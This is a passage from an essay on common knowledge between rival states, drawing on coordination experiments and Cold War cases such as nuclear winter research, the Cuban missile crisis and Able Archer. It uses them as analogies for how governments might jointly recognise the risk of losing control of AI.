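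The researchers varied how the players learned the price. With private knowledge, a messenger told the baker the price but said nothing about what the butcher knew. In one form of shared knowledge, the baker knew that the butcher had also heard the price, but the butcher didn't know that the baker had. In another, the butcher knew that the baker had heard the price, but didn't know that the baker knew the butcher had heard it too. With common knowledge, a loudspeaker announced the price to everyone. Thomas told the Harvard Gazette, in *Understanding common knowledge* (2015), that about 15% of people tried to cooperate with private knowledge, about 50% with shared knowledge and 85% with common knowledge. *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, the Association for Psychological Science's account of a talk by Steven Pinker, one of the researchers, gives similar figures of about 10%, just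 under half and about 90%.

Later work extended the finding to groups. *The Role of Mentalizing in Coordinating Cooperative Behavior and Social Norm Cognition* (Deutchman, 2023) used a game in which a group benefits only if its members' contributions reach a minimum. People gave more when the minimum was common knowledge, apparently because they were more confident that the others would give. By the age of six, children could use common knowledge to coordinate.

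Common knowledge therefore makes a large difference, as the theory predicts. But about half of Thomas's participants also took the risk with only shared knowledge, and other experiments suggest that this can be a mistake. In *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020) asked 802 people to play a game about two colleagues who arrive at work ten minutes apart. Each knows only their own arrival time. They want to meet in the canteen, but anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later must go straight to the office. If they go to different places, both get a penalty up to 921 times larger than the smallest penalty in the game.

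Someone who arrives at 8:50 should choose the office, because the colleague might arrive at 9:00. Someone who arrives at 8:40 should also choose the office, because the colleague might arrive at 8:50 and reason this way, and the same goes for every earlier time. This chain of doubt also arises between states with slightly different estimates of *r*. Participants still tried repeatedly to meet in the canteen, even when they had the shallowest shared knowledge and had already been penalized for earlier failures. Bolander and colleagues think that after a few levels people can no longer tell shared knowledge from common knowledge.

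*Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) reports both sound and unsound inferences of this kind. In one of its two small studies, participants watched cartoons of two security guards who see somebody spill coffee, then judged whether one guard had reason to hold a belief, nested 18 levels deep, about the other's beliefs. When the guards watched the spill in full view of each other, 89.5% of participants correctly said yes. When each guard watched from behind a bookshelf, unaware of the other, 17.5% wrongly said yes. Two of the three researchers had made a similar mistake when they designed the study, and the third caught it.

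The participants in these experiments were individuals with little or nothing at stake, and governments have advisers who can reason more slowly. Still, the results suggest two ways the theory could mislead. Officials may cooperate after a few assurances even when, by strict logic, they should not, which would help if both sides did it. But one side may also assume that the two share an understanding when the other has not noticed one, and hold back alone.

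### Chwe on public events

*Beyond unison*, a paper on joint music-making, summarises the political scientist Michael Chwe's argument in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that public rituals create common knowledge. When people would cooperate if they expected others to, accurate private information isn't enough, because it doesn't reveal what the others expect. A ceremony can solve this problem, since everyone who attends sees everyone else attending. Standing in a circle works especially well, because each person can see that all the others can see.

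De Freitas and colleagues cite a commercial example from Chwe. Viewers of a prominent advertisement for a new technology standard learn about the product, but they can also be confident that many other people have seen the advertisement, which matters because the standard is useful only if others adopt it. De Freitas and colleagues also distinguish an event that is merely obvious from one that is obviously public. If the residents of an apartment block each peer through a crack in the curtains and see vandals in the courtyard, the vandalism is obvious to all of them, but none of them knows what the others have seen.

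On this view, an alarming AI incident that two intelligence services each study in secret is like the vandalism in the courtyard. However, a ceremony also has to persuade its audience. Chwe's account explains how audience members come to know that everyone heard a speech, but they may also know that nobody believed it.

### Five criteria for judging a mechanism

A summit, a scientific report or a hotline might make the danger common knowledge. The theory and the experiments suggest asking whether each is public, simultaneous and hard to fake, whether both sides use the same words, and whether the people who decide see it.

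Two leaders who talk behind closed doors can see each other listening, which makes the conversation "public" between their governments even without the press there. A televised speech may create less common knowledge if neither government can tell whether the other took notice.

Halpern and Moses show that strict simultaneity cannot be achieved in practice, but they also describe weaker forms of common knowledge that arise when everyone learns a fact within a known time. A delay of a few seconds on a telephone line is harmless. But if one government states its fears and the other may or may not answer within a year, the first spends that year like the general who has sent his messenger, not knowing whether the message got through.

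Both governments should sign the same clearly worded statement, because different or vague wording can leave each side doubting what the other meant. Pinker and James Lee asked people to judge what the characters in a story believed after one made a proposition, either bluntly or with a hint. According to the Association for Psychological Science, participants stayed certain at every level of belief about belief when the speaker was blunt, but grew less certain with each further level when he hinted. People often hint so that they can later deny what they meant, and diplomats have similar reasons to prefer vague phrases. A shared text in English and Chinese also needs a translation that both governments accept.

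The payoff example shows why a declaration of fear should require a sacrifice that an insincere state would refuse to make. If a declaration would persuade the rival to hold back, a state that privately puts *r* at 0.1 would gain by making one falsely, because racing alone is worth 7 to it and a two-sided race only 0.25. It would sacrifice up to 6.75 to deceive its rival. A state that sincerely puts *r* at 0.3 gains 8.25 from replacing a two-sided race with joint restraint, so only the sincere state would make a sacrifice between 6.75 and 8.25. A government might easily misjudge that narrow range. Evidence that the rival can check for itself avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on anyone's sincerity.

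Finally, the warning has to reach people who can change policy. Gray's messenger might be lost on the road, but a message between modern governments is more likely to be lost inside the receiving government, between the scientist who hears it and the leader who needs it. If it has to go through two offices and each passes it on 75% of the time, the sender can be only 56% confident that it arrived, which is too low for restraint at *r* = 0.3. A private meeting between leaders avoids those offices, but it may produce no agreed text, and the officials who carry out policy may never learn what the leaders said.

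## What did Soviet and American research on nuclear winter achieve?

Nuclear winter is the hypothesis that smoke from cities burned in a nuclear war would block sunlight and chill much of the Earth, ruining harvests even in countries far from the fighting. It is the closest Cold War precedent for rivals learning of a danger from shared evidence, since American and Soviet scientists calculated the effect within months of each other in 1983 and announced that they agreed. Declassified American documents also show what US officials thought of the finding and what they believed the Soviet government thought of it.

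### How burning cities could cool the Earth

A nuclear explosion over a city starts fires through the heat of its fireball and by breaking gas lines and fuel tanks. Burning oil, plastics and asphalt produce a sooty smoke that strongly absorbs sunlight. Big fires can lift this smoke 10 to 15 kilometres within minutes. Rain washes out some of the soot, but the sun heats the rest, and the warmed air carries it up towards the stratosphere, where there is no rain to remove it. The ground below cools in the shade. SCOPE's *Physical and Atmospheric Effects*, a volume from an international study of 1985–86, estimated that 30 million tonnes of soot spread over the northern mid-latitudes would cut sunlight at the ground by at least 90%.

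Scientists largely overlooked the effects of smoke from a nuclear war until 1982, when Paul Crutzen and John Birks drew attention to them in the Swedish journal *Ambio*. A group of Americans was already studying the dust that nuclear explosions throw up. Their interest began with dust storms on Mars, which warmed the upper air and cooled the ground. They added smoke to their calculations, and in December 1983 Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published *Nuclear winter* in *Science*. Most people call it the TTAPS study, after the authors' initials.

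Their base case was a war of 5,000 megatons (a megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT), with about a fifth of that force falling on cities and industry. According to the CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984), a secret assessment coordinated by several US intelligence agencies, the war in the base case would put 225 million tons of smoke into the air. Sunlight in the northern mid-latitudes would fall by more than 95% for over a week, and temperatures would stay below freezing for about three months. In many of the team's simulated wars of several thousand megatons, land temperatures could fall to between −15 and −25°C.

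The TTAPS team's more surprising result was that land temperatures still fell below freezing for months in a much smaller simulated war, in which 1,000 warheads of 100 kilotons each (100 megatons in all) exploded over about 100 cities. A 3,000-megaton attack on military targets that avoided cities had milder effects. However, the team made different assumptions about smoke for the small war than for the base case, so those two scenarios are not directly comparable.

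If so few weapons could cause a nuclear winter, a country could destroy all its enemy's missiles in a surprise attack, suffer no retaliation, and still starve. The finding therefore lowered the value of striking alone, much as a higher risk of disaster lowers the value of racing alone in the payoff example. Sagan suggested the threshold might lie between 500 and 2,000 warheads. The CIA doubted there was a sharp threshold and thought the effects would get worse gradually. It also pointed out that winds might make the Soviet Union somewhat colder than the United States, so the two sides might not have faced quite the same danger.

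### The Soviet calculations

Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov, of the Soviet Academy of Sciences' Computing Center in Moscow, had results on nuclear winter by August 1983. Aleksandrov was a mathematician whose superiors had moved him into climate research in 1976. He visited the United States in 1978, 1980 and 1982 under scientific exchange agreements dating from 1972, and used a Cray-1 supercomputer at the National Center for Atmospheric Research. He also obtained two versions of an American general circulation model, a program that divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and calculates how air and heat move through it. He simplified the model for a Soviet BESM-6 computer, which took 40 hours to simulate one year, compared with about eight minutes on a Cray-1.

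The TTAPS model represented the atmosphere as one column of air over an average point on land, so it had no winds and no oceans to release heat. The Soviet researchers Aleksandrov and Stenchikov were the first to test nuclear winter in three dimensions, and in 1984 they let the smoke move in their model. But they found a temperature drop of about 40°C over the United States, while other studies that allowed for the oceans found about 10°C. The CIA blamed their use of the equivalent of about 700 million tons of smoke, compared with 100 to 300 million in the TTAPS study, and their assumption that smoke and dust absorbed all the sunlight, when 50 to 70% was more reasonable.

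Sagan (1983), writing in *Foreign Affairs*, thanked his Soviet colleagues for "organizing independent confirmation" of a climatic catastrophe. Goure (1985), in *Soviet Exploitation of the "Nuclear Winter" Hypothesis*, a report for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency, objected that the Soviet scientists had taken their war scenarios and smoke values from Western papers and their model from an obsolete Western one. US Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger made the same objection to Congress in *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (1985), but his report repeats some of Goure's sentences almost word for word, so it adds little independent support. The CIA agreed with both men, though it acknowledged that a few Western scientists considered the Soviet research original.

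The critics were mostly right. The Soviet model gave some reason to think that the cooling would still occur in a more realistic atmosphere, but researchers could not use it to check how much smoke a war would produce, which was the biggest uncertainty. As with Aumann's coin tosses, two matching estimates provide less support for a conclusion if they rest on the same evidence.

A more convincing check came from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, which finished an internal study of a 5,300-megaton war in August 1983. According to *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024), a National Security Archive posting copied by Portside, the study found that northern land would cool by 5 to 10°C on average and by up to 30°C in places. The study described this as in "qualitative accord" with the TTAPS findings. Edward Teller, the laboratory's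 founder and a promoter of missile defence, wanted to refute or weaken the hypothesis, but he conceded that nobody had ruled it out.

Borrowing did help shared belief in one way. Common knowledge in Lewis's sense depends on shared background information and standards of inference, and a Soviet team that ran an American model on American data shared much of this with American researchers. The CIA concluded that Soviet leaders who had heard about nuclear winter had "essentially the same scientific basis" for understanding it as American leaders.

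### How the finding became joint

The TTAPS team presented its results at a conference in Washington on 31 October and 1 November 1983. Aleksandrov spoke there in person, and scientists in Moscow, including Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the Academy of Sciences, took part by satellite television. Everyone heard the same claims at the same time and could see the others hearing them. In December, two US senators, Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield, sponsored a joint forum in Washington, where the Soviet physicist Sergei Kapitsa said that the conference had shown "a general agreement on all the main points".

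This was close to common knowledge, but only among scientists. Velikhov was the person most likely to take it to the Soviet leadership. He said he had personally briefed the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, and Nikolai Ogarkov, who had been chief of the General Staff. He had also founded a committee of Soviet scientists against nuclear war and campaigned against American missile defence, and he later worked with Americans on seismic monitoring of nuclear tests. His access to Soviet leaders made him a useful messenger, but his campaigning gave American officials a reason to doubt what he said.

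The wider scientific community produced its own assessment through SCOPE, the Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment. SCOPE's parent body, the International Council of Scientific Unions, had called in September 1982 for a report that would be "unemotional, nonpolitical, authoritative". Malone writes in *Nuclear Winter* that 300 scientists from more than 30 countries worked on it for three years. Pittock, Ackerman and colleagues wrote the volume of *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War* on physical effects, and their collaborators included the Soviet climate modellers Aleksandrov and Golitsyn.

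The SCOPE volume avoided both worst-case and minimum assumptions. In a war of about 6,000 megatons between spring and early autumn, land under dense smoke could become 20 to 40°C colder than normal within days. A winter war would have much weaker effects at first. Like other studies, the volume assumed that rain would remove 30 to 50% of the smoke on the first day, and it called this a major uncertainty in every assessment. The study as a whole concluded that the smoke could do more harm globally than the explosions themselves.

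SCOPE answered to scientific unions, so no government had to endorse or even respond to its conclusions. The United Nations' *Study on the climatic and other global effects of nuclear war* (1988) had more official standing because the General Assembly had asked for it.

The exchanges also had limits. Soviet scientists did not supply data from their country's old atmospheric nuclear tests, despite repeated American requests. They never answered Sagan when he asked which war scenarios they thought likely, presumably because their government kept its own studies of such wars secret. The CIA reported that Moscow had not taken up proposals to run the Soviet and American models on identical inputs, which would have shown whether the two sides disagreed about the smoke or about the atmosphere. The agency also reported that senior officials had apparently vetoed joint experiments.

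Aleksandrov disappeared in Madrid around 1 April 1985, on his way home from a conference, and nobody has established what happened to him. People have suggested defection, kidnapping and murder, without good evidence for any. The exchanges continued without him, although he had known both countries' computers best. Golitsyn and Turco reviewed and reaffirmed the SCOPE findings in 1988, and Stenchikov was still publishing on nuclear winter with American colleagues decades later.

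### How cold would it get?

The early estimates soon met objections. Weinberger cited a Pentagon-funded analysis of 3,500 hypothetical targets outside cities, which found that forest and grass fires would make over 30 times less smoke in July than the TTAPS study implied, and almost 300 times less in January. This weakened the early estimates less than the numbers suggest, because wildfire smoke contains little black carbon and SCOPE considered it secondary to smoke from cities. In December 1984, the US National Academy of Sciences reported a "clear possibility" of severe effects over much of the northern temperate zone, but with large uncertainties. A Pentagon advisory panel thought the evidence could not rule out either months of freezing weather or no long-term effect at all.

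In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, who had co-written an early paper on the subject, published *Nuclear Winter Reappraised* in *Foreign Affairs*. Their three-dimensional model accounted for ocean warmth and for rain that removed smoke. It produced milder and shorter cooling, which they compared to autumn. They dismissed the prospect of human extinction but still thought the damage to farming could be severe. *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter*, a journal article on the controversy, cites a January 1990 *New York Times* report headlined "Nuclear Winter Theorists Pull Back" and a reappraisal that the TTAPS team published that month.

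These arguments were public in the United States, but Goure found no published Soviet criticism of the TTAPS or Aleksandrov models. Yet the CIA knew that at least two senior Soviet climate specialists, Mikhail Budyko and Kirill Kondratyev, had criticised the Computing Center's work. An American official who read only Soviet publications would have seen more agreement among Soviet scientists than there was.

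Research faded after the Cold War and revived in the 2000s, when scientists began to worry about a war between India and Pakistan, according to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024). Robock lists dozens of papers published since then in *Climatic Consequences of Nuclear Conflict*. For one of them, in 2007, Robock, Luke Oman and Stenchikov ran a modern climate model with 150 million tonnes of smoke, their estimate for a war in which the United States and Russia used their whole arsenals. They again found catastrophic consequences. Scientists still disagree about the amount of smoke. In 2019 Robock and two colleagues published a rebuttal of Jon Reisner's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which had calculated that a war between India and Pakistan would put far less soot into the stratosphere.

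Congress asked for a new review, and the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) found major uncertainties at every stage between the explosions and their consequences. It recommended that US agencies organise systematic comparisons of the models. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, described scientists as divided. However, *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), from Pugwash, a scientists' organisation that promotes disarmament, reported that with large amounts of soot, some models still give a greater drop in temperature than the last ice age. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly set up an independent panel on the effects of nuclear war, which is due to report in 2027, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. The panel has 21 members, and the last comparable UN study dates from 1988, according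 to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Appoints independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*.

Nuclear winter was in one respect an easier problem than loss of control of AI, because Soviet and American scientists accepted the same physics. They could compute the cooling and trace a disagreement to a particular number, such as the tons of smoke per city. Nobody has comparable equations to predict whether an AI system with given abilities will use them against its operators.

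### What each government made of it

Ronald Reagan took nuclear winter seriously enough to raise it himself. In a February 1985 interview, quoted in Robock's lecture slides, Reagan said that many reputable scientists believed no one could win a nuclear war. He recalled a nineteenth-century volcanic eruption that had brought snow in July, and asked what a whole nuclear exchange would do. The National Security Archive (2022) records that he called nuclear winter "theoretically possible". Official interest continued after the publicity faded. A 1988 study by several US agencies, also held by the Archive, projected severe disruption of food supplies.

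Weinberger sent his report to Congress the month after Reagan's interview. He accepted the mechanism but said that nobody could predict the size of the effect even roughly, and concluded that American policy was already sound. He argued that the finding strengthened the case for the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's programme to develop defences against missiles. Even a single layer of defences, he wrote, might reduce the climatic effects more than any arms cuts that Moscow was likely to accept soon. American officials had acknowledged the danger in public and used it to support the programme that Velikhov was campaigning against. The Pentagon also funded a little research on the subject, spending $400,000 in 1983 and planning to spend $2.5 million in 1986.

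Some people had argued that fear of nuclear winter would deter a Soviet attack by itself. Weinberger, the US defence secretary, answered that the United States could not be confident that Soviet leaders expected such effects, and so could not relax. He added that whatever the science showed, the understanding should be "commonly held by all of the nuclear powers", and that Soviet behaviour was not helping. He was asking for something very like common knowledge and reporting that it did not exist.

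His distrust had some basis. The CIA described a large, well-organised propaganda campaign to influence Western scientists and, through them, their publics and leaders. Soviet hosts sometimes drafted a conference's final statement before the foreign participants arrived. Soviet scientists admitted in private that their results were uncertain, but told the public that the effects were certain and severe, and that as little as 100 megatons could end life on Earth. Such declarations might restrain the United States and required no concession from Moscow, so the Soviet government would have made them even if it did not believe them.

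Warning about the effects of nuclear war had once been politically risky even for Soviet leaders. Goure recounts that in March 1954 the premier, Georgi Malenkov, said that a nuclear war would destroy world civilisation. His rivals in the leadership forced him to retract the statement by late April, and the party journal attacked the idea again after he fell from power. In the 1980s the Soviet government was more willing to see nuclear winter publicised abroad than by dissidents. Knoblauch (2014), reviewing the historian Paul Rubinson's work, describes how Vladimir Brodsky of the Moscow Trust Group demonstrated to publicise nuclear winter and was later put on trial for "aggravated hooliganism".

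The CIA suggested that a big increase in Soviet food stockpiles might show that leaders had begun to take nuclear winter seriously. Such a sign would have been harder to fake. Soviet civil defence planned for about 30 days of survival after an attack, but leaders who expected the harvest to fail would have to plan for about a year. Goure's study covered the period up to April 1985 and found no effect on Soviet civil defence or weapons programmes.

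The CIA expected no change in Soviet nuclear policy, partly because the science was not yet convincing, but more because, in its view, Soviet leaders could see no response to nuclear winter in American weapons programmes. If the CIA was right, each government looked for evidence of fear in the other's conduct and found none.

### Did it help to end the arms race?

*How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far* (Robock, Xia and colleagues, 2023) makes the strongest claim for the research, that it helped end the Soviet-American arms race. The strongest evidence it offers is Mikhail Gorbachev's statement to the journalist Mark Hertsgaard in 2000 that the Soviet and American models had been a great stimulus to act. The physicist Frank von Hippel, who worked with Velikhov's committee, told Retro Report that Gorbachev himself said the finding had increased his concern about nuclear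 war and the arms race.

The American assessments do not refute this, because the CIA completed its report three months before Gorbachev came to power in March 1985 and admitted that it did not know what Soviet leaders privately believed. Rubinson (2014) consulted both Soviet and American documents for *The Global Effects of Nuclear Winter* and found that the theory had resonated in both countries. In Knoblauch's summary, Congress largely ignored the theory, but some Soviet leaders, including Gorbachev, listened.

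Gorbachev's recollection in an interview 15 years later is weak evidence for why he acted, especially when the reason does him credit. A record from 1985 to 1987 of Politburo members citing nuclear winter as a reason for a particular concession would be much stronger evidence. Gorbachev also had a failing economy and a large military budget to cut. The historian Lawrence Badash thought nuclear winter was scientifically plausible but concluded that it did little to shape policy. It can't explain why the United States agreed to the 1987 treaty abolishing the two countries' intermediate-range nuclear missiles, because Reagan had proposed abolishing them in 1981, before anyone had published research on the smoke from a nuclear war. It may, however, have made Gorbachev more willing to agree.

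The first of the five links between evidence and conduct held despite the disputes over temperature. The second held weakly, since American officials accepted nuclear winter as a serious possibility but not as a forecast. Soviet leaders had probably heard the same evidence, and Gorbachev at least seems to have believed it. The chain broke at the fourth link, which required each government to see that the other was convinced. If nuclear winter influenced Gorbachev's arms cuts, it was probably because he feared it himself, not because he knew that Washington did.

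## Did Cold War crises teach both sides the same lesson?

Nobody has seen a nuclear winter, so Soviet and American leaders had to take the danger on scientists' word. In a crisis, leaders experience a danger themselves, and sometimes each side sees the other experience it too. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, both superpowers' leaders learned how easily they could lose control of events, and each side knew that the other had learned it. They learned fewer of the same lessons from later crises, often because one side knew things that the other didn't.

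### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade. On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent him a long private letter, which the US embassy in Moscow translated and cabled home as a *Department of State Telegram* (1962). Khrushchev wrote that he knew the United States would answer a Soviet attack in kind. He added that the Soviet Union would do the same if the Americans attacked first, and that he thought Kennedy understood this too, judging by their conversation in Vienna the year before. By writing this, Khrushchev let Kennedy know both his first-order belief about retaliation and his higher-order belief about what Kennedy understood.

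Khrushchev compared the crisis to a knotted rope, with himself and Kennedy holding the ends. He warned that "the more the two of us pull, the tighter that knot will be tied", until even the man who had tied it could not undo it. He added that if war broke out, neither of them could stop it.

Khrushchev was less candid elsewhere in the same letter, where he insisted that the missiles in Cuba were purely defensive and called the blockade piracy. But Kennedy could see the danger for himself, so he did not have to trust Khrushchev about it.

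The letter travelled slowly. According to the time stamps printed with an online copy of *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), a messenger delivered it to the embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m., and it reached the White House at 9:15 p.m. If the second time is Washington's, that took more than eleven hours.

Two days later the leaders settled the crisis in public. Moscow broadcast Khrushchev's message of 28 October 1962, in which he thanked Kennedy for his "sense of proportion" and agreed to withdraw the missiles. Kennedy (1962) replied before the official text had arrived and released his answer to the press that afternoon. He wrote that both men "were aware that developments were approaching a point where events could have become unmanageable". Each of them already knew this, but Kennedy had now said it publicly. Khrushchev had also acted on his fear by agreeing to give up his missiles.

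Kennedy had to explain an accident as well. During the crisis an American aircraft had strayed over Soviet territory on its way back from the North Pole, where it had been sampling the air for traces of Soviet nuclear tests. Kennedy attributed the flight to a serious navigational error by the pilot, said he regretted the incident and promised precautions. After that, neither leader could easily blame the whole danger on the other's malice.

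On 20 June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct communications hotline, which Kennedy (1963) called a first step towards reducing the risk of war by accident or miscalculation. They had discussed the idea before the Cuban missile crisis. According to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Hot Line Agreement Entered Into Force*, preliminary talks began in 1954, and both countries' draft disarmament treaties covered rapid communications in early 1962. PNND, a network of legislators who support nuclear disarmament, describes the crisis as the "final, compelling impetus" for the agreement.

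The terms given in FAS's *Hotline* required each government to keep the link working on its own territory and deliver messages promptly to its head of government. This made warnings less likely to be held up by officials. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, Washington used the line to keep Moscow from misreading the American fleet's movements, according to the commentary printed with the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963).

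Kennedy's public reply had also named a nuclear test ban as a priority. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning tests everywhere except underground. Talks had begun in 1958 and the public was anxious about radioactive fallout, so the crisis was not the only cause. But each side gave up tests that its weapons designers wanted, so the treaty was better evidence of concern than any letter.

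The crisis also taught the two sides some conflicting lessons. Kennedy had secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. Because few people knew this, many Americans believed for years that Khrushchev had backed down simply because Kennedy stood firm. The Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov told an American negotiator that the United States would never be able to do this to his country again, and over the next decade the Soviet Union caught up in long-range missiles. Both governments had learned to fear a loss of control, but the American government could also conclude that threats work, and the Soviet government that it needed more weapons.

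### The 1983 war scare

In early November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise to practise its procedures for using nuclear weapons. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader since 1982, had long worried about a surprise attack. When he was head of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, he had told its officers in speeches that their main objective was "not to miss" an enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike (National Security Archive, 2018).

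*The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) lists some new and alarming features of NATO's manoeuvres in autumn 1983: an airlift of 19,000 American soldiers under radio silence, new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, and aircraft that taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads.

Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on alert. The fullest American account is a 1989 memorandum by Leonard Perroots, who was a senior intelligence officer with the US Air Forces in Europe during the alert. It appears in an *Editorial Note* to the State Department's official history of US foreign policy. American eavesdroppers learned that fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had orders to arm one squadron in each regiment and keep it ready to attack within 30 minutes. Perroots's commander asked whether to raise the readiness of American forces,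 and Perroots advised him to wait and watch. About a month later, a report revealed that the alert of a Soviet air army had included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. Perroots wrote that he was not sure what he would have advised had he known this at the time.

American intelligence agencies at first treated Soviet talk of war as propaganda. In May and August 1984 they reported that Soviet leaders did not perceive a "genuine danger of imminent conflict". British officials, who had an agent, Oleg Gordievsky, inside the KGB, were more worried. According to Jones and colleagues, the version of the American assessment meant for NATO allies left out every mention of Able Archer, so even countries that had taken part in the exercise did not hear how Soviet forces had reacted.

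The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent panel, reviewed the evidence in 1990 and was much more alarmed. It concluded that Washington might inadvertently have put its relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger". It also criticised the agencies for assuming that because Americans knew they would not start a war, Soviet leaders must believe it too. Jervis had found the same mistake in Acheson's remarks about NATO. But the board's report stayed secret until 2015, so Soviet leaders could not use it to learn that Washington had changed its mind.

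It is harder to say what Ronald Reagan learned. A week after the exercise, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to tell them nobody in America intended to attack. According to another document, quoted by the National Security Archive, he thought "maybe they are scared of us" and wanted to explore this with them face to face. In June 1984, he read a CIA memorandum on the signs of Soviet alarm and called the events "really scary".

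Robert McFarlane, Reagan's former national security adviser, gave a different account in 1988. He recalled that Reagan thought the Soviets were either paranoid, which Americans should not let bother them, or faking fear to sway American policy. He also said Reagan had always planned to build up American strength in his first term and turn to diplomacy in his second. The National Security Archive (2025) argues that the diary contradicts McFarlane, and it does show that Reagan wanted to reassure Moscow. But neither the diary entry nor Reagan's daily intelligence briefings during the exercise mentioned Able Archer, so the exercise probably had little to do with what he wrote that week.

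Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), doubts that Soviet leaders were ever close to launching a pre-emptive strike. In archives across the Soviet bloc, he found military reports that treated Able Archer as a familiar exercise, and an East German report that described much of its script beforehand. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, would have had to approve a strike, but its first meeting after the exercise dealt only with domestic matters. Soviet forces ended their alert on 9 November, just as the exercise moved on to simulated nuclear strikes, when frightened commanders would have been most watchful. Miles traces most of the evidence for a near-catastrophe to Gordievsky, whose story later writers repeated, citing one another.

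Miles makes a strong case about the top leadership, but he cannot rule out danger at lower levels, because he accepts that some units raised their readiness and many Soviet files are still closed. The Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, also said publicly on 19 November that NATO's exercises were becoming hard to tell from real deployments. Even the National Security Archive, which takes the scare seriously, found no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent.

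In either case, Able Archer gave the two governments little common knowledge. Reagan came to suspect that Soviet leaders feared an American attack, but Mikhail Gorbachev, then a Politburo member, and Georgii Kornienko, the deputy foreign minister, both said that the exercise never came to their attention. At their Geneva summit in November 1985, Reagan and Gorbachev jointly declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Because they agreed on the text and issued it publicly, each leader knew that the other had endorsed it.

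### A false alarm that stayed secret

On 26 September 1983, six weeks before Able Archer, a Soviet satellite system reported a mass launch of American missiles. Soviet commanders would have had at most 25 minutes to respond. The watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, immediately judged the alarm false, and the General Staff accepted his judgment. Miles takes this as evidence that Soviet officers did not expect an attack, because frightened officers would have questioned such a quick dismissal.

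The incident could have taught both governments that a machine might give them a false reason to start a war and only minutes to find the mistake. But the Soviet government kept it secret, and the world learned of it only in the 1990s. The officers who ran Able Archer therefore did not know that the Soviet warning system had just failed. That failure would have been a good reason to make the exercise less realistic.

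Publicity alone would not have been enough to teach both sides the same lesson. In November 1979 a training program made American computers falsely display a large Soviet attack, and the press soon found out. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Jimmy Carter to complain. He treated the false alarm as an American failure, although Soviet equipment would produce one of its own four years later.

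A government can also keep what it has learned secret. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. According to Miles, the Politburo decided in November that it would not shoot down the next foreign aircraft to make the same mistake. The decision was sensible, but American officials had not heard about it and so could not count on it.

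### Chernobyl

A reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power station, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing to the outside world until the evening of 28 April, when it issued a statement of only a few sentences. By then, workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, did not speak about the accident on television until 14 May. He accused Western politicians and journalists of exploiting it, but he proposed an international system of early warning and extended a Soviet pause in nuclear testing.

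In a 2006 essay, *Turning Point at Chernobyl*, Gorbachev wrote that the disaster had opened his eyes like nothing else, and that a single Soviet missile could contain a hundred Chernobyls. As with his remarks on nuclear winter, he was recalling his motives many years later, but this time there is earlier evidence, because he compared the accident with nuclear war in his speech of May 1986.

The Soviet government became more open within months. In August 1986 its scientists gave foreign experts in Vienna a long, detailed report on the accident, though they blamed the operators more than the reactor's design. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, the member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). It came into force a month later and now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy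 Agency. The convention covers accidents that could release radioactive material across a border in amounts that matter for another state's safety.

Governments had agreed on a narrow lesson, that a country should warn others quickly when something goes wrong, but they agreed less about the danger itself. Western officials could point out that the Chernobyl reactor lacked the strong containment buildings usual in the West, and conclude that their own reactors were safe. The convention also relies on the country that has had the accident to recognise that it is serious and report it. An incident channel for AI would have the same weakness.

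### Learning or overconfidence?

In *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, Nye (1987) argued that the superpowers had learned from their nuclear rivalry. He distinguished simple learning, in which new information changes only a government's methods, from complex learning, which changes its priorities. The amount of learning differed across the five areas he examined: the destructive power of nuclear weapons, problems of controlling them, their spread to other countries, the stability of the arms race, and the structure of each side's deterrent forces. Nye also thought that learning helps to create shared rules, and that these rules affect what governments learn. The hotline is a good example, since the two governments agreed to modernise it in 1971, 1984 and 1988, long after the crisis that had prompted it.

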